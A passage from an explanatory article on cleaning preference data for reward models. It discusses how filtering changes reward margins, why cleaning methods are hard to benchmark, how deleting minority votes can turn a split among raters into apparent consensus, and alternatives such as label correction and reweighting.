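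The filtered reward models were about as accurate on held-out labels as models trained on random subsets, but their margins were larger, which implied that they would be more accurate. Larger margins weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, so some of the higher win rates may come from letting the language model change more.

The gains from large curated datasets such as Skywork-Reward-V2 are also hard to attribute to better labels, because curation changes the mix of pairs too.

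*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, notes that no ground truth exists for whether a preference label is correct. It therefore judges cleaning methods by the models trained on the cleaned data, and suggests building a benchmark with some human-verified labels. Until one exists, a filter that removes unpopular preferences could look successful if the judge of the trained models shares the majority's tastes.

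### What filtering deletes

Critics object that filters remove hard or unpopular preferences along with mistakes. Pan and colleagues warn that heuristic methods can discard difficult but correct examples. When Lin and colleagues kept less than half of the data, win rates generally fell. They suggest that the reward model learned an overly simple preference from the remaining pairs.

Filtering can also make a split among raters look like a consensus. If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry margin is 0.85. If a filter removes two thirds of the votes for B, A's share rises to 87.5% and the margin to 1.95, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. A language model trained against these scores will produce B much less often.

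Developers don't have to delete labels they suspect are wrong. CleanRM keeps every label and corrects it, and RE-PO adjusts how much each one counts. But adjusting a label can be worse for a rater with an unusual but genuine preference than deleting it. When RE-PO estimates that a label has a 16% chance of being correct, it trains the model mostly toward the response that the rater rejected.

Some minority labels are mistakes, so keeping them all would preserve misclicks as well as real preferences. Asking the same rater about a flagged pair again later can help separate the two. Rater identities can also help. If the flagged labels come from a few people who consistently agree with each other, those people probably share a preference, and a developer can decide openly whether to follow it.
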